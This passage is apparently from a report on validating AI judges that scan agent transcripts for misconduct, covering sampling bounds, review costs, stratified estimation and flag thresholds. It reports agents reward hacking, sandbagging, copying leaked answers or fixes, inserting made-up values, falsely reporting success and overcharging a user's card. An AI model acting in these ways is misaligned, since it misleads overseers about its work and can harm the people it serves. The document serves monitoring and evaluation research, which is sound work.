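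A small random sample of human grades doesn't solve this. One hundred random runs contain one case of misconduct on average, and none 37% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, adding unlimited grades from this judge helps at most as much as collecting 15% more human grades. The misconduct rate may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a single deleted database can matter more to a release decision.

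### The cost of reviewing flags

Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to read a run and earns $100 an hour. Reading all 10,000 runs would take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000, or $5,000 for each case found. If a judge grades every run at $0.80 each, the grading costs $8,000 and having the person review the 585 flagged runs costs $29,250. The total is $37,250, or $414 for each of the 90 cases found. The developer spends 93% less than by reading every run, but misses ten of the 100 cases.

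A judge that points to the suspicious step can speed up the review. *HackBench*, a test set in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), measures how well a judge can identify which numbered commands in a research agent's run were part of a hack. If pointing to the step cut the review to ten minutes per flag, reviewing the 585 flags would cost $9,750. Tests of the Universal Verifier showed that people often change their verdicts after reading a judge's reasoning, so the reviewer still needs enough context to disagree with the judge.

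### Zero cases in 300

In this example there are ten cases among the 9,415 unflagged runs, but the developer doesn't know that. Suppose people read 300 of those runs, chosen at random, and find no misconduct. If the true rate among unflagged runs were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

So the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs read.

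Finding no misconduct in a sample of 300 unflagged runs rules out a large amount of undetected misconduct, but it doesn't show that the judge catches most cases. If the judge had caught 90 cases and missed 94, which is 1% of the unflagged runs, its detection rate would be only 49%. If it had missed ten cases, a sample of 300 would include none of them 72% of the time.

To show that the judge detects at least 80% of the misconduct, the developer would have to read about 1,250 unflagged runs and find no cases. If the judge had missed ten cases, there would be only about a one-in-four chance that a sample of that size contained none of them. If the sample contained one or two, the developer would have to read even more runs to establish the same bound.

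Reviewers miss things too. If a reviewer notices a share h of the misconduct, the number of clean runs needed to rule out a rate of r is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h × r)

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) also allowed for missed violations in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They calculated that people who notice 80% of violations would need to read about 75 transcripts to rule out a violation rate of 5%, while an automated scanner that notices only half would need about 120. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take 373 transcripts for people and 598 for the scanner.

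These bounds hold only if the runs are independent and come from the same agent and tasks as the runs the developer cares about. Three hundred clean runs of one version are weak evidence about the next. A bound of 1% may not be reassuring for an agent that will complete a million runs, since it allows for up to 10,000 cases of misconduct.

### Log inspection on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

For the leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues inspected 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks with Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour described in a rubric. They used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort as the model. The rubrics covered instruction violations, tool failures, self-correction, verification of results, obstacles in the environment, and cheating. The team started with simple questions and refined them, usually into a full decision tree. On TAU-bench, a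 test of airline customer service, they counted only clear cases of cheating, such as using leaked answers or manipulating the grading.

The search found problems that the benchmark scores had hidden:

- On AssistantBench, which asks agents to research questions on the web, agents came across the correct answer in eight cases, either in a copy of the benchmark's dataset or in a research paper. In two of the three published examples the agent carried on without using it, so finding an answer was not always cheating.
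- On CORE-Bench, one agent read an axis label from the plotting script instead of running it. Another inserted made-up values into the code after it failed to run.
- On TAU-bench, agents booked flights with the wrong payment card. One charged $2,010 to a user whose budget was $1,000. The benchmark gives such a run the same zero as a harmless failure.

The inspection also showed that the official TAU-bench agent had real test examples in its prompt. The team had already spent $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to exclude the results.

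People then checked some of the flags and found a precision of 87% for 49 flagged runs on AssistantBench, 100% for 31 on CORE-Bench and 94% for 36 on TAU-bench. But these checks covered the rubrics for instruction violations and verification, not the one for cheating. This matters because precision depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. On AssistantBench, the judge flagged instruction violations in 67% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. The judge in the example above would have a precision of about 95% on behaviour that common, but 15% on misconduct that occurs in 1% of runs.

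Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision because misses are much harder to find in long transcripts. The true number of cases on AssistantBench could therefore be higher than the eight the judge found.

The team did not report the cost of the inspection. The leaderboard's runs averaged about 115,000 tokens each, so reading all 2,184 transcripts once at GPT-5's input price of $1.25 per million tokens would cost roughly $314. The actual cost could be lower, because the token count includes earlier text repeated in an agent's calls, or higher, because each transcript had several rubrics and may have been read more than once. Inspecting a few transcripts before starting a full evaluation would cost far less than the invalid TAU-bench runs did.

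### Testing judges of misconduct against human labels

The largest of these validation sets is MALT, which METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, built from 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, of which 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed a behaviour of interest. On the reviewed transcripts, the best judges caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones at a false alarm rate of 5%, close to the rates in the worked example. The AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Seeing the agent's private reasoning helped judges detect sandbagging much more than reward hacking, where it made little difference because reward hacking usually shows in the code.

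METR warns that these results may not carry over to real misconduct. Only 103 of the transcripts show unprompted reward hacking, and many of the others come from agents that METR had instructed to misbehave, often in obvious ways. The share of bad runs in MALT is also not an estimate of how often agents misbehave. METR expects about 6% of the 8,229 unreviewed "benign" runs to be mislabelled, so a perfect judge would appear to have a false alarm rate of about 6% on them.

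Mohl and colleagues looked for flaws in benchmarks, including cases where an agent had access to the answer. In one case, an agent asked to fix a software bug found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. Human reviewers checked 333 of the 1,081 transcripts that two scanners had searched for this problem. The reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts, which may have raised their measured agreement with the scanners.

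A third study, *BenchShield* (2026), gave a model the task description, the agent's transcript and the score, but no records from the grading system. The test apparently used 40 runs with reward hacking and 40 without. The table shows the results of all three studies, with the precision each judge would have if 1% of runs contained misconduct.

| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 1% misconduct |
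|---|---|---|---|
| Best judges, METR | 80–90% | 5% | 14–15% |
| GPT-5.4, access to answers, Mohl and colleagues | 70% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, access to answers, Mohl and colleagues | 42% | 5% | 8% |
| Transcript-only judge, *BenchShield* | 35% | 62.5% | 0.6% |

The last judge did worse than chance. A transcript shows what the agent tried, but it may not show whether the attempt affected the score, and what counts as cheating depends on the benchmark. For instance, Mohl and colleagues' scanners flagged nearly every run on a hacking benchmark because looking for hidden information was part of the task.

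*HackDetect*, the method that Shao and colleagues used, gives the judge the benchmark's rules, the submitted work, the score record and relevant parts of the transcript. It counts a case only if the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it and the grader gave credit for the result. It therefore doesn't count an agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, although a developer concerned about the agent's intentions might still want to know. A program also rejects any citation to an event or file that doesn't exist.

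Simpler tasks are easier to judge. On unambiguous programming-contest problems in *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses, but the paper predicts that judges will do worse on large code bases. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) provides 517 labelled coding trajectories and has the detector examine them in groups, so that unusual ones may stand out.

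An auditor can check for false reports of success by recomputing the result. In *RECLAIM* (2026), where agents try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, treats the agent's final report as unverified and runs its own scoring scripts on the saved files. Three people each scored a share of the 396 runs without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their scores, the auditor had an F1 of 0.82 on whether the agent had reproduced the claim. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many false reports the auditor caught.

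Agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. People then labelled 31 mostly difficult runs. Of the 25 with clear labels, each judge matched the human label on only 19. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, but were wrong on five of those 23. The paper rightly treats this as an audit of hard cases, not an estimate of overall accuracy.

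In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people labelled 120 decisions by four judges without seeing the judges' answers. The judges agreed with the people 88% of the time (kappa 0.76), while the two people agreed with each other 93% of the time (kappa 0.85). The judges' precision was 0.91 and their recall was 0.86. However, each sample had only 15 items, and half of the judges assessed whether a text openly described a hack, which is easier than finding one in a long run.

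### Anthropic's tools

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, generates scenarios to test for a chosen behaviour, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of 11 judge models with the researchers' own scores for 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92, so the difference between the two models is uncertain. The researchers had also refined the prompts by studying these two models' mistakes.

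Opus's scores matched human scores best at the low and high ends of the scale, which is useful because Bloom counts a behaviour as present at a score of 7 or more. But a correlation doesn't give a false alarm rate, and 40 transcripts across 12 behaviours are too few to calculate that rate for each behaviour.

Anthropic has used a related tool, Petri, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model tests the target in simulated scenarios, and a judge scores the transcripts so that people can read the most concerning ones. Anthropic's announcement of Petri gives no figure for how closely the judge agrees with people. The judge only needs to rank transcripts well to help people choose which to read, but its scores would need validation before being used to publish a misconduct rate.

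In a study where Claude agents did alignment research, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts, and it reported cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%). The company is "cautiously optimistic" that this is most of the cheating, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning. But the announcement describes no human check of the 39 flags and gives no miss rate or cost. A judge that wrongly flagged 2.4% of honest transcripts would produce about the same number of flags even if no agent had cheated.

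### Stratified sampling

To estimate the misconduct rate and the judge's detection rate, a developer can divide the runs into groups, or strata, by the judge's score. People then read a large share of the high-scoring runs and a small share of the low-scoring ones. Each run they read is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, as in PPI with a non-uniform sample. The estimated number of cases is the sum of the weights of the confirmed cases. Horvitz and Thompson published this method in 1952.

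In the example, people might read all 585 flagged runs, a third of the 915 runs with borderline scores, and 300 of the other 8,500.

| Judge's score | Runs | Runs read | Weight | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 585 | 585 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Borderline | 915 | 305 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Low | 8,500 | 300 | 28.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,190 | | 93 | 99 |

The estimated misconduct rate is 0.99%, and the estimated detection rate is 90/99 = 91%. Without weights, the detection rate would appear to be 90/93 = 97%.

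If eight of the ten missed cases are borderline and two have low scores, the standard error is about eight cases. Reading 1,190 runs chosen at random from all 10,000 would cost the same and have a standard error of 27. However, finding a single case among the 300 low-scoring runs would add 28 to the stratified estimate. If none is found, the low-scoring group could still contain about 85 cases at the 95% bound, and the developer should report that bound next to the estimate.

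Mohl and colleagues used this design, aiming to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. People confirmed an ambiguous answer format in 20 of the transcripts they read, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of those, an apparent detection rate of 70%. Weighting lowered the estimate to 25% (95% interval 13% to 51%), because each missed case in the sample represented many unread ones.

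Such wide intervals are hard to avoid. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate of the detection rate needs about 100 confirmed cases. To find that many, a random sample would need about 1,000 transcripts at a prevalence of 10%, and 10,000 at 1%. Even with stratified sampling, the team struggled to find 100 cases of any one type of flaw.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold for flagging catches more misconduct but also sends reviewers more runs without misconduct. If a review costs C and a missed case costs M, a run is worth reviewing when its probability of misconduct is greater than C / M. For example, if a review costs $50 and a missed case costs $5,000, any run with more than a 1% chance of misconduct is worth reviewing.

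As with cascades, choosing the threshold on labelled runs is safer. The next table compares three thresholds on the 10,000 runs, using assumed error rates. Its costs include reviews and misses, but not the judge's fees.

| Threshold | Detected | False alarm rate | Flags | Review cost | Total if a miss costs $500 | Total if a miss costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 1% | 169 | $8,450 | $23,450 | $158,450 |
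| Medium | 90% | 5% | 585 | $29,250 | $34,250 | $79,250 |
| Loose | 97% | 20% | 2,077 | $103,850 | $105,350 | $118,850 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one catches 20 more cases and adds $20,800 in review costs, so the move is worthwhile if a missed case costs more than $1,040. Moving to the loose threshold is worthwhile only if a missed case costs more than about $10,700.

Combining two judges is another way to set the threshold. When Mohl and colleagues flagged a transcript if either judge did, they caught 75% of the cases where the agent had access to answers, with a false alarm rate of 20%. A stricter rule, which averaged the two scores and rounded down, caught 39% with a false alarm rate of 4%. The first rule is better for finding problems when people will review the flagged transcripts, but the stricter one suits a team with little time for review.

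If a flag has automatic consequences instead of leading to a review, a false alarm has its own cost, F. The developer should then act only when the probability of misconduct is above F / (F + M), where M is the cost of a miss. If discarding a good training run costs $1 and training on a dishonest one costs $20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Wrongly disqualifying a leaderboard entry might do ten times as much harm as missing a dishonest one, which gives a threshold of about 91%. Few of the judges tested so far are reliable enough to justify disqualification without a person reading the run first.
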